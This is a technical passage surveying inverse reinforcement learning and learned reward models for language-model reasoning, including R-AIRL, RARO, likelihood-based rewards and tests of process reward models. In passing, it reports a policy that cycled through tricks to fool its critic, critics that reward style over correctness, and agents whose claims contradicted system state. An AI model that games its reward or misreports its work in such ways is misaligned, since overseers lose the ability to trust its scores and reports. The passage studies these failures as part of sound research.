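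Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They used a fifth of the usable trips to learn weights for 22 features of a route, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. On the remaining trips, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 75.3% for an earlier method that chose weights to separate the driver's route as clearly as possible from the alternatives, and 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. The model predicted the drivers' routes well, but its weights may not reflect what the drivers cared about, because other rewards would predict the same routes.

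### The learning rule

To fit the reward, the learner makes the expert's solutions as probable as possible. The logarithm of a demonstration's probability is

$$\log P(y_E\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_E\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y_E)}{\beta}-\log Z(x).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the reward. The gradient of $\log Z$ is the average gradient of $r/\beta$ over traces that the model itself would write under the current reward. The gradient of the average log-probability is therefore

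$$\nabla L=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\nabla r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\nabla r]\Big).$$

Each update raises the reward of the expert's traces and lowers the reward of the policy's. Suppose all three pen traces start with a reward of 0, $\beta$ is 1 and the expert writes A. The gradient is then +0.67 for A and −0.33 for each of B and C. If the expert writes A 58% of the time and B and C 21% each, the updates stop once A's reward is 1 higher than the others'. If the expert only ever writes A, the updates never stop, because the policy always leaves some probability on B and C, and moving it to A would improve the fit. Most datasets have only one solution per problem, so developers have to limit the reward or stop training early.

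The second average takes the most computation because it requires the best policy for the current reward, and the reward changes with each update. Ziebart and colleagues could compute this average efficiently on a map of 300,000 road segments. There are far too many possible texts for that, so *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) alternates between updating the reward and training the policy on it with GRPO.

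Adversarial methods hand the reward update to a classifier. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, the classifier estimates the probability $D$ that a sample came from the expert, and the policy earns a reward for samples that the classifier takes for the expert's. Training the classifier raises its output on expert samples and lowers it on the policy's, in line with the rule above. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier has

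$$D=\frac{P_E}{P_E+\pi},\qquad \log\frac{D}{1-D}=\log\frac{P_E}{\pi},$$

where $P_E$ is the expert's probability of writing the trace and $\pi$ is the policy's. For the careless expert and a policy that writes each pen trace a third of the time, $D$ is 0.63 for A and 0.39 for B. The log-odds are 0.55 and −0.45, a difference of 1, which is the true difference in reward. But once the policy matches the expert, $D$ is 0.5 for everything and the classifier no longer contains any reward.

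Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), from Fu and colleagues in 2018, builds the policy's probability into the classifier:

$$D=\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi}.$$

Since $\pi$ is already known, training only has to find $f$, which ends up as $\log P_E$. For traces A and B that is −0.55 and −1.55, still a difference of 1 after the policy has caught up. (With a reference model that favoured one trace, $f$ would include that preference as well.)

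Both methods can need a lot of data. In Sapora and colleagues' tests on a simulated walking robot, GAIL scored 790 points with 10 demonstrations and 1,982 with 200. AIRL scored 2,108 with 200, and a policy trained on the true reward scored 2,675. Text adds another difficulty, because a classifier can often recognise an expert's writing without judging the reasoning. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) warn that simply labelling expert traces as good and the policy's as bad encourages the classifier to learn style. For example, if textbooks use "hence" where the policy uses "so", the classifier rewards "hence".

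### How this differs from plain imitation

Supervised fine-tuning also maximizes the probability of the expert's solutions. If the reward can give every trace its own score, inverse reinforcement learning has the same optimum, because for any distribution over traces that the reference model can generate, there is a reward that produces it. With unlimited data and perfect training, the two methods then produce the same policy, and inferring a reward only makes training slower.

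Fine-tuning and inverse reinforcement learning differ when the reward is simpler than the policy. Suppose the reward depends only on whether the steps are valid and whether the answer is right, and the single demonstration is trace A. Fine-tuning on A does not directly train the model to produce the solution that takes the discount first, but the inferred reward scores that solution as highly as A. This works mostly because whoever chose the two features had already decided what good reasoning is. A neural network that scores the whole text isn't limited to those features and might reward the £8 in A's second line.

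Unlike fine-tuning, the learning rule also uses the policy's own mistakes, because it samples trace C from the policy and lowers its reward. An inferred reward can also help a policy outperform the expert. A policy that imitated the careless expert perfectly would write A 58% of the time, but best-of-N selection with the inferred reward would choose A whenever it appeared among the samples. This only works if the expert's lapses were mistakes. If the expert wrote B in 21% of cases because B suited some readers better, optimising the reward harder would remove useful variation.

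How accurate the reward must be depends on its purpose. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) notes that an imitator can use an incorrect reward, provided it helps to reproduce the expert's behaviour. A developer who wants to grade other people's solutions or outperform the expert needs a correct one.

### What the method assumes about the expert

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert pursues one fixed reward, but in practice a collection of solutions comes from many people with different aims. An exam candidate writes for marks, a textbook author for students and a researcher for referees. A single reward fitted to all three mixes their aims and matches none of them, much as the Bradley–Terry model averages annotators who disagree. Even one person's behaviour may not fit the usual formulas. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification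 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a large body of evidence that people don't discount the future the way most methods assume, and that they are often sensitive to risk where the methods assume they are neutral.

The expert must also be close to optimal, and how close depends on how the expert is modelled. There are three common models. An optimal expert always takes a best step. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses each step with a probability that rises exponentially with the step's value, assuming that all later steps are optimal. A maximum-causal-entropy expert instead allows for randomness in its later steps, which for text gives the same whole-trace formula as above. Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which departures from each model are harmless, given unlimited data.

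| Assumed expert | Departures that preserve the best policy | Departures that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any in which the best steps remain the likeliest and every step is possible | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong β |

According to the Boltzmann row, the inferred reward can still have the right best policy when the expert's choices don't fit the formula. For example, the expert could take the best step 40% of the time and two bad ones 30% each. But the best step must be the most common one. If most authors skip a justification that a careful reader would want, a learner will infer that skipping it is correct.

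To infer the reward correctly, the learner must also have the right model of how the expert errs. Suppose one opening leads to a single elegant solution with reward 1, and another leads to ten clumsy solutions with reward 0. A maximum-entropy expert with $\beta=1$ gives these openings weights of 2.72 and 10, so it picks the clumsy one 79% of the time. A learner that assumes the expert is Boltzmann-rational will infer that the clumsy opening is better. A learner that wrongly assumes a maximum-entropy expert can also be misled. Suppose three solutions are equally good and two of them share an opening. An expert who chooses between the two openings by tossing a coin writes the third solution half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. A maximum-entropy learner then scores the third solution 0.69 higher, only because it doesn't share its opening with another solution.

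Learning the expert's habits and the reward together doesn't solve this. A solver who wants £6 and always picks the best trace for that goal writes A, and so does one who wants to avoid £6 but always picks the worst trace for that goal. According to Skalse and Abate's 2024 survey of earlier work, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simple explanations can't rule out degenerate answers when the habits and the reward are both inferred from the same behaviour. Evidence that the expert is competent has to come from outside the demonstrations.

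### How small errors become large ones

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a roughly correct model of the expert does not, in general, give a roughly correct reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. For any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, such as the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can shift the inferred reward by a distance close to 1.

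The pen traces show one way this can happen. If A is worth 0.01 more than B and C, the expert with $\beta=1$ writes it 33.6% of the time. If A is worth 0.01 less, the expert writes it 33.1% of the time. These rates differ by only half a percentage point, so an estimate from a few hundred solutions could easily get the sign wrong. An expert who writes A 96.5% of the time clearly shows that A is the best trace, but 1,000 demonstrations would contain only about 18 each of B and C, so which of those two scores higher could still depend on chance.

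A slightly wrong discount can also produce an error of 0.5, at which two rewards are almost unrelated. Shaping terms cancel only under the discount they were built with. If the learner's discount is off by 0.01 and the potential reaches 1,000, a spurious reward of 10 remains at that step, which can outweigh a true reward of 1. A slightly wrong model of how actions change the world can cause an equally large error.

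These results describe the worst case over all possible rewards, and some of the risk does not apply to written solutions. Adding a step to a text has exactly one result, so the learner knows how actions change the state. Developers can also rule out rewards with very large potentials, although this may exclude the true reward. Chan and colleagues found in experiments that a wrong model of the expert can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves.

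Cao and colleagues showed that combining behaviour from several environments also reduces the ambiguity. For example, a quarter of the total equals the price of a pack for 12 pens but not for 24, so a solution for 24 pens would show which amount the expert subtracts. This assumes that the same reward applies to both problems, as Ziebart and colleagues assumed for taxi trips to different destinations.

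### Solutions that leave out the search

A demonstration can mislead a learner when it omits steps that mattered. A mathematician may try several approaches, test small cases and find an error before writing a textbook proof, but the printed proof includes none of this. A learner who treats the proof as a full record of the reasoning may conclude that experts never try anything that fails.

Suppose a reference model abandons an approach in 10% of its traces, but only 0.1% of textbook solutions do. With $\beta=1$, the maximum-entropy formula scores a trace with an abandoned approach about 4.7 lower than one without. In the pen example, a sound solution scored only 1 higher than a faulty one. A policy trained on this reward would learn to stop exploring, and on a hard problem it might write what looks like a finished proof without having found one.

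The learner is wrong about which options the author had. The author chose among finished proofs, but the learner assumes the author chose among all possible traces of thought. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied such mistakes about an expert's options and found that some are catastrophic for the inferred reward.

One remedy is to collect demonstrations that include the search, which is easier with a machine as the expert. Reasoning models write out their false starts, although the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. Cai and colleagues instead treat the reasoning as hidden. If $a$ is the expert's visible answer to a question $q$ and $z$ is the unseen reasoning, the probability of the answer is a sum over everything the policy might have thought first:

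$$\pi(a\mid q)=\sum_z \pi(a,z\mid q).$$

The sum has too many terms to compute, so they infer a reward for the answer alone and let the policy reason freely before giving it. If the answer is a whole proof, the policy can abandon ten approaches before writing it without penalty. The demonstrations then don't directly teach the policy how to search, so it has to learn that by trial and error, as it would with an answer checker.

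## Learning to reason from demonstrations without an answer checker

Two recent systems apply inverse reinforcement learning to written reasoning. R-AIRL, from Fanconi and colleagues, learns from experts' full solutions, while RARO, from Cai and colleagues, learns from experts' answers and has the policy produce its own reasoning. Both teams wanted to outperform supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations without an answer checker. They often did, but in both systems the expert's answer partly substitutes for a checker.

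### R-AIRL: a critic that scores tokens

R-AIRL adapts AIRL, which turns a classifier's output into a reward. The classifier, or critic, is a copy of the policy's language model with a new output layer. It estimates the probability that each token belongs to a good trace, and the token's reward is the log-odds of that probability.

Fanconi and colleagues include expert and policy text in both the good and the bad examples to keep the critic from learning style. The good examples are the expert's traces and any policy trace whose final answer matches the expert's. The bad examples are the policy's other traces and copies of expert traces with planted errors. For GSM8K, a program plants the errors by flipping arithmetic signs, changing numbers or swapping the answer with an earlier figure. For the other datasets, ChatGPT writes plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong option. In the pen problem,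 if trace A is the expert's, the policy's trace B counts as good and its trace C as bad.

The critic first trains alone for 250 updates. In each later round, the policy generates eight traces per question, then the critic gets three updates and the policy gets one GRPO update. The researchers tried scoring only the last token, every fifteenth token and every token. Even when every token is scored, the method averages the scores into one reward per trace, so a bad step also lowers the reward for the sound steps in its trace.

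The team tested three models on GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects, with up to ten options) and MedReason (medical exam questions). The R-AIRL column uses the reward on the last token only.

| Task | Model | Supervised fine-tuning | R-AIRL | Reward from an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% |
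| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 91.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 57.1% |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5% | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4% | 68.9% | 71.8% |

R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine settings, but only the three gains on GSM8K are clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty, which is about two points either way for each figure. Those gains may come mainly from R-AIRL avoiding damage that fine-tuning caused. Huang and colleagues measured 88.2% on GSM8K for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before they trained it, so imitating the benchmark's short human solutions probably made Qwen2.5-7B worse. On the other two datasets, language models wrote the demonstrations, and the two methods'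 scores were much closer.

Scoring more tokens made training less stable. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 78.8% with a score on every fifteenth token, and to 38.4% with a score on every token. The researchers attribute this to the critic's errors in scoring individual tokens, which add noise to the reward. Qwen3-4B was barely affected, reaching 89.6% with a score on every token.

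### Whether R-AIRL does without a checker

R-AIRL needs no separate answer key because the expert's solution already contains the answer. It compares the policy's final answer with the expert's, as a simple answer checker would. In an ablation on GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy was 31% without this comparison and 56% with it. Adding planted errors to the version with the comparison left accuracy between 56% and 58%.

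A developer who can match answers this way could also use the match directly as the reward. The last column of the table in effect reports this method, which did better in all nine settings. For a proof or an essay, no policy trace would match the expert's text, so every policy trace would count as bad, and the critic could go back to recognising style.

R-AIRL adds a critic that can score solutions to new questions whose answers nobody knows. Choosing among 16 solutions by the critic's reward beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 comparisons, by up to 17.4 points. Random choice is a weak baseline, though. On GSM8K solutions from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, majority voting over 16 attempts raised accuracy by 15.6 points, while choosing by the critic's reward raised it by 11.3. Weighting each vote by the critic's reward raised it by 16.4. The critic helps more than voting when there are few attempts.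 With only two, it raised accuracy by 6.0 points, compared with 0.3 for voting.

Fanconi and colleagues also used critics built on Llama and Qwen3 to choose among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions. Accuracy improved in all 18 combinations of training and test datasets, including those where the two differed. This suggests that the critics probably don't rely only on patterns specific to their own policies.

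The critic can also locate errors, at least planted ones. The team changed one number or operator in a correct GSM8K solution and looked for the largest drop in reward. In the best result, a Llama critic that scored every fifteenth token put the drop within seven tokens of the error 86.1% of the time, against about 56% by chance. The result on a stricter test is more impressive, because the Llama critic that scored every token put the drop within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, when chance would give about 12%.

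However, the critic saw these same kinds of error in training. For errors that models make naturally, the paper gives only individual examples, not a success rate. The critic would probably miss the false reason in trace B, because that reason involves no altered number or sign and the matching rule counts the whole trace as good.

### RARO: comparing answers, with ties

RARO needs only a question and the expert's answer. One language model serves as both the policy and the critic. For each question, the policy reasons freely and produces 16 answers. The critic receives the question, the expert's answer and one of the policy's answers. It writes out its reasoning, then picks the better answer or declares a tie.

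| Verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's answer is better | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| The policy's answer is better | 0 | 1 |

These are the tie rewards for mathematics. GRPO then updates the shared model on the policy's and the critic's texts together.

Ties matter most when the policy does well. Suppose the expert's answer and all 16 policy answers are £6. A critic forced to choose can only guess, so about half of the policy answers receive 1 and half receive 0, and training reinforces some and suppresses others at random. If the critic can declare a tie, all 16 receive 0.6. The critic's own reward encourages it to do so when its chance of picking the expert correctly is below 55%, because a tie then has a higher expected reward than a guess.

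To keep the critic from forgetting, Cai and colleagues draw half of its comparisons from a replay buffer, a store of answers from earlier rounds. Without the buffer, the policy cycled through a few tricks that fooled the critic, returning to each one after the critic could no longer detect it.

They removed one component at a time from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepMath, a large collection of varied mathematics problems.

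| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic judges each answer alone | 36.9% |
| Critic gives a verdict without reasoning | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the first two drops could be due to chance. The last two bring the method down to the level of supervised fine-tuning, at 35.7%. A critic that didn't reason first ended up calling everything a tie, so the policy had nothing to learn from.

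Even the working critic declared a tie about 70% of the time. The policy's final accuracy was only 41.3%, so many of these ties probably involved wrong answers that the critic couldn't identify. The policy still received a reward of 0.6 for those answers, whereas an answer checker would have given 0.

### RARO's results

The team tested RARO on two tasks that a program can check and one, writing poetry, that it can't. In Countdown, one of the checkable tasks, the model must combine four numbers into an expression equal to 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert answers. For poetry, the expert answers were poems by published poets. GPT-5 wrote a prompt to fit each poem, and later judged whether the model's poem or the original was better.

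| Training | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Wins against expert poems, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with model-written reasoning | 12.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| Reward for making the expert's answer probable | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reward from an answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

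On Countdown, RARO performed almost as well as training with an answer checker. The policy learned to try expressions, reject them and keep searching, although the expert answers never showed this process. Its accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 reasoning tokens to 61.3% with 4,096, while the fine-tuned model stayed at 40.7% regardless of the limit. The critic isn't shown the policy's reasoning, so it doesn't penalize errors there. In one published trace, the policy calls 36 "too low" for a target of 24 and repeats some expressions before finding a correct one on its twentieth attempt.

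The DeepMath comparison puts fine-tuning at a disadvantage. The team removed the dataset's worked reasoning because RARO can't use it, so the fine-tuned model learned to answer without showing any work and did slightly worse than the untrained one. RARO clearly makes better use of answers alone, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would beat fine-tuning on the full solutions.

RARO also uses the expert's answer much as a checker would. On mathematics, the critic is instructed to decide which of two answers is correct. In a published example, it works out a double integral, gets π and picks the matching answer. Rewarding the critic for choosing the expert's answer trains it to choose correctly, so the expert answers serve as its answer key. For DeepMath, comparing answers with a program is more accurate and takes less compute. Each RARO update took 32% longer than one with a checker,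 and on Countdown RARO also needed more updates. The mathematics results are best read as a trial run for tasks like poetry, where no such program exists.

Both teams also relied on a checker outside training. They saved several versions of each model and reported the one with the best accuracy on held-out questions. A developer with no way to measure accuracy would have to choose a version some other way, which matters for methods whose performance can get worse during training.

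### Rewarding reasoning that makes the expert's answer probable

A simpler use of expert answers needs no critic. The policy writes its reasoning $z$ for a question $x$, the developer appends the expert's answer $a^\star$, and the reward is the probability that the policy gives to that answer:

$$r(z)=\pi(a^\star\mid x,z).$$

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, show that this reward equals the average reward from a checker that accepts only the expert's exact text. Suppose the expert's answer is "£6" and, after a particular piece of reasoning, the policy would give that answer nine times in ten. The checker would then give 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, while the new reward is always 0.9. Training is less noisy because the reward no longer depends on which answer is sampled.

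They trained on questions from many subjects and tested on MMLU-Pro. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when a second language model checked the answers. At 1.7 billion parameters, the two methods scored about the same, at 46.9% and 47.0%. All the training answers had fewer than seven tokens, which suits the method because short answers can be worded in few other ways.

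The probability of a long answer is too small to be a useful reward. If the policy gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Reasoning that raised each token's probability to 0.91 would make the answer about nine times as likely, but the reward would still be almost zero. The logarithm of the answer's probability would rise from −21.1 to −18.9, which is a large enough difference to learn from. *RLPR* (2025) instead handles length by averaging the probabilities of the individual tokens.

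*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these variants on short mathematical answers and on long texts, including proofs. The log-probability was the only reward that worked in every setting. On short answers, it matched or beat a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. On long texts, it only matched supervised fine-tuning, and the policy's reasoning shrank to almost nothing. Rewarding longer reasoning or adding a KL penalty preserved the reasoning but lowered performance. One possible explanation is that much of a long text's probability depends on wording, which a plan written beforehand does little to predict.

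The two teams disagree about whether to use the logarithm of the probability. With the log-probability, training makes the expert's answer more likely after every trace, however bad the reasoning. Even after trace C, which works out £5, the policy would learn to answer £6. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this teaches models to write reasoning that doesn't fit their answers. To avoid this, they weight the answer's update by the answer's probability. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the log-probability didn't reduce accuracy on short answers, but accuracy doesn't measure whether the reasoning fits the answer.

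Cai and colleagues compared RARO with this family of rewards, which failed on Countdown, scoring 2.2%. They suggest that the untrained model's probabilities contained too little information. The task may also have contributed, since several expressions can equal 24 and the reward favours only the expert's. Their poetry comparison is less fair, because their log-probability reward stops falling once the log-probability drops below −10. Almost any poem is far less probable than that, so good and bad reasoning would earn the same reward. They also tried a per-token version without this limit and reported the better of the two results.

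Several papers from 2026 try to make such rewards less dependent on exact wording, or more detailed. In *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026), the policy gives an answer, and the reward is the probability it then assigns to the expert's answer. If the policy answers "six pounds", the expert's "£6" should be likely, so a different wording can still earn a high reward. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the log-probability to distinguish between responses that a checker would give the same mark. All these methods assume that the policy can judge its own output, and *DARL* (2026) states this assumption explicitly.

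*P2S*, by Zhong, Liu and colleagues, extends the idea to steps without asking the expert for any reasoning. The policy is given the question and the expert's answer and writes several solutions. The method keeps the one that makes the answer most probable as the reference solution. A step in a new trace earns a reward if it makes some later part of the reference solution more likely. The method uses these rewards only when every trace in the group fails to reach the right answer, which is when GRPO would otherwise learn nothing. On a reading task that involves arithmetic, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 70.7%, compared with 67.6% for the method of *RLPR* and 68.4% without the step rewards. The reference solution can still contain a false step like the one in trace B.

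*Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) describes a more direct option for cases where full expert solutions and a checker are both available. The policy receives the beginning of a correct solution and writes the rest. If the result is wrong, training uses the expert's ending instead.

### Style and substance

Shorter expert answers contain less style to copy. A DeepMath answer may be a single number, so RARO's critic can judge little besides whether it is correct. R-AIRL's critic takes whole solutions as input, including the expert's layout and phrasing, and a poem is nearly all style. Supervised fine-tuning copies style along with everything else, which is an advantage when the developer wants the expert's style.

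If a critic's reward follows format more closely than correctness, the critic may have learned style. Fanconi and colleagues measured both correlations in the ablation described above. Without answer matching, the reward's correlation with correctness was only 0.18. Matching raised it to 0.47, and planted errors raised it to 0.54 and cut the correlation with format from 0.28 to 0.11. Planted errors help because the corrupted solutions are wrong but keep the expert's style.

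Another test is to give the critic pairs of correct answers, only one of which is the expert's. If it can still pick out the expert's answer, it must be using something other than correctness. During training, the warning sign is a learned reward that rises while accuracy on held-out questions doesn't. In R-AIRL, this happened mostly when the critic scored more tokens. A fall in the critic's own accuracy towards 50% is ambiguous, because the policy may have become as good as the expert or may only have learned to sound like one.

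Poetry has no independent measure of accuracy, so these tests are much harder to run. GPT-5 judged the poems behind RARO's 25.0% win rate, and a policy trained to score well with one language model may have learned features that another also scores highly. The critic's written reasons aren't reassuring. In the published example, they credit the winning poem with a "static and inventive feeling" and call the other "an abstractus timeframe-filled poem". The rewards also oscillated during training, which Cai and colleagues say could reflect either real ambiguity between good styles or harmful instability. Blind comparisons by human readers would be stronger evidence than GPT-5's judgments.

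None of these results comes from a large model. The largest had 8 billion parameters for R-AIRL, 7 billion for RARO and 3 billion for Zhong and colleagues. RARO trained with at most 2,048 tokens of reasoning, a sixteenth of R1-Zero's initial limit. Qwen3-4B scored below 5% on AIME, a school mathematics competition, after training with either R-AIRL or fine-tuning, whereas R1-Zero reached 77.9%. On Countdown, RARO's score fell from 54.4% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 49.7% with a 3-billion-parameter model. Scores from training with a checker fell by about as much, so the critic probably isn't the cause. R-AIRL and RARO also started from models without reasoning training, and Cai and colleagues leave applying RARO to a model that already reasons well to future work.

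## Testing a reward model before relying on it

A reward model can seem reliable for reasons unrelated to sound reasoning, so it needs testing before anyone uses it to choose answers or train a policy. A developer can check whether the model picks correct answers, whether it finds the wrong step in a flawed solution, and how its scores change after a known alteration to a reasoning trace. A model that passes one of these tests can fail the others.

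### Comparing selection with voting and the upper limit

The simplest test is best-of-N selection, in which the reward model picks one of N solutions to each problem. The accuracy of its picks means little without a baseline and an upper limit. The baseline is the accuracy of majority voting, which needs no reward model. The upper limit is the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions has the right answer.

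Zhang and colleagues reported both figures for their reward models. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks.

| How the solution was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Preliminary model, soft continuation labels | 64.4% |
| Preliminary model, human labels | 64.9% |
| Preliminary model, hard continuation labels | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 66.2% |
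| Finished process reward model, 7B | 67.6% |
| Outcome reward model, 72B | 68.9% |
| Finished process reward model, 72B | 69.3% |
| Upper limit (any of the eight correct) | 74.7% |

All three preliminary models did worse than voting, but the finished 7-billion-parameter model beat it by 1.4 points out of a possible 8.5. Some benchmarks leave almost no room for improvement. On GSM8K, for example, voting scored 96.7% and the upper limit was 98.1%.

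The result also depends on the solver. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) used solutions from QwQ, a Qwen reasoning model, to problems from MATH and OlympiadBench. Voting averaged 56.1%, seven process reward models scored between 72.7% and 75.1%, and the upper limit was 88.0%. Two of those models, Math-Shepherd and Skywork, had scored below voting in Zhang and colleagues' test. A developer should therefore run the test with the solver they plan to use.

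The method for combining step scores also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for models trained on continuation labels, while the product or the lowest score worked better for models trained on human or judge labels. A continuation label already estimates the chance of reaching a right answer from that point, so multiplying several counts the same evidence repeatedly. The table uses the product for all the process models, which puts the two trained only on continuation labels at a disadvantage.

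### Checking whether the model finds errors

ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues' set of expert-marked solutions, directly tests the ability to find errors. For each of its four parts, the team chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. An error could be a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or a missing justification. Many right answers were reached through faulty steps, so only 241 of the 1,000 Omni-MATH solutions were sound.

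If a model finds the first wrong step in a share $a$ of the flawed solutions and passes a share $b$ of the sound ones, its score is

$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

For Zhang and colleagues' model trained on the public Math-Shepherd labels, the shares on Omni-MATH were 4.0% and 95.0%, so its score is 2 × 4.0 × 95.0 / 99.0, or 7.7. An ordinary average would have been 49.5, even though the model missed nearly every error.

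The F1 score doesn't show how a model fails. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) separates three mistakes: passing a flawed solution, rejecting a flawed solution at the wrong step, and rejecting a sound one. Rejecting at the wrong step may do little harm when the model is used to choose among whole solutions, but it puts the penalty in the wrong place when the scores are used to train a policy. Models that output a number also need a cut-off below which a step counts as wrong. Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off for Skywork's models on the GSM8K part of their benchmark and applied it to the other parts, though it may not suit harder problems.

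| Model | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 31.5 |
| Skywork, 7B | 42.1 |
| Zheng and colleagues' model, trained on PRM800K | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to find errors | 61.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues' finished model, 7B | 73.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues' finished model, 72B | 78.3 |
| o1-mini, prompted to find errors | 87.9 |

Skywork's score of 42.1 was the highest for a public process reward model when the benchmark appeared in December 2024. A model from Zhang and colleagues beat it the following year. In September 2026, Gan and colleagues reported beating Zhang's model by 4.2% on the MATH part, but Zhang's model still had the higher overall score. The benchmark may favour Zhang's model somewhat, because the same Qwen team built both, and Qwen models wrote many of the test solutions as well as the model's training solutions.

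### Why the two tests can rank models in opposite orders

Zhang and colleagues gave both tests to models that differed in their training labels.

| Training labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation labels | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judging model | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human labels | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Public Math-Shepherd labels | 64.3% | 28.9 |

The first three models rank in opposite orders on the two tests, and the fourth comes last on both. The best-of-8 differences are small, and one benchmark, Minerva Math, accounts for more than two-thirds of the gap between continuation and human labels. Song and colleagues tested seven models and found almost no relation between the models' best-of-8 results and their scores for detecting planted errors (rank correlation −0.05). Much of the best-of-8 ranking could be noise, because those results were only 2.4 points apart.

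The reversal also has a systematic cause. Best-of-N counts a choice as correct whenever the answer is right, so a good process reward model can lose points by rejecting right answers with flawed steps. Suppose seven of eight solutions to the pen problem are versions of trace C, with the wrong answer £5, and the eighth is trace B, which has the right answer but a flawed step. A good process reward model finds an error in all eight and may choose C, which counts as a failure. A model that scores only the answer chooses B and succeeds. If the group also included trace A, which is sound, both models could choose it. The conflict should therefore arise mostly on hard problems, where sound solutions are rare. In ProcessBench, 32.2% of the OlympiadBench solutions with right answers contained a wrong step.

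ProcessBench's four parts contain 521 solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Averaged over the four parts, Zhang and colleagues' finished 7-billion-parameter model located the error in 53.9% of these solutions, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on human labels and 13.9% for the public Math-Shepherd model. These averages count each part equally, although GSM8K has only seven such solutions and Omni-MATH has 259. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 27.8%, largely because it caught four of the seven in GSM8K, but it caught only about 17% of all 521.

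It also helps to check which step gets the lowest score, since that score largely determines the product of the step scores. For four public models, including Math-Shepherd and Skywork, it was the final step in more than 40% of solutions. If the lowest score were equally likely to fall on any of eight steps, the figure would be 12.5%. The final step usually contains the answer, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models have in effect become outcome reward models. Continuation labels encourage this, because the last step's label is the answer checker's mark. An actual outcome reward model with 72 billion parameters, applied to each partial solution, scored 38.9 on ProcessBench, higher than several process reward models.

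### Changing one thing at a time

Ordinary solutions differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which differences affect the score. In a controlled test, the developer changes one thing and knows in advance whether the score should rise, fall or stay the same.

| Change to trace A | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Write "25% of £8 is £3" and continue to £5 | Lower score at step 3 |
| Replace step 3 with B's false reason and keep £6 | Lower score at step 3 |
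| Reword every step | No change |
| Restate step 2 several times | No change, if repetition isn't a fault |
| Add "clearly" to each step | No change |
| Pair the trace with an unrelated question | Much lower score |

Tests with planted errors need unaltered traces as controls, because a model that rejects everything also rejects every planted error. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) scores checkers of AI agents' work by how much more often they flag faulty runs than clean ones. For faults in which an agent's claims contradicted the actual state of the system it worked on, one checker scored −0.94, meaning it flagged clean runs far more often than faulty ones.

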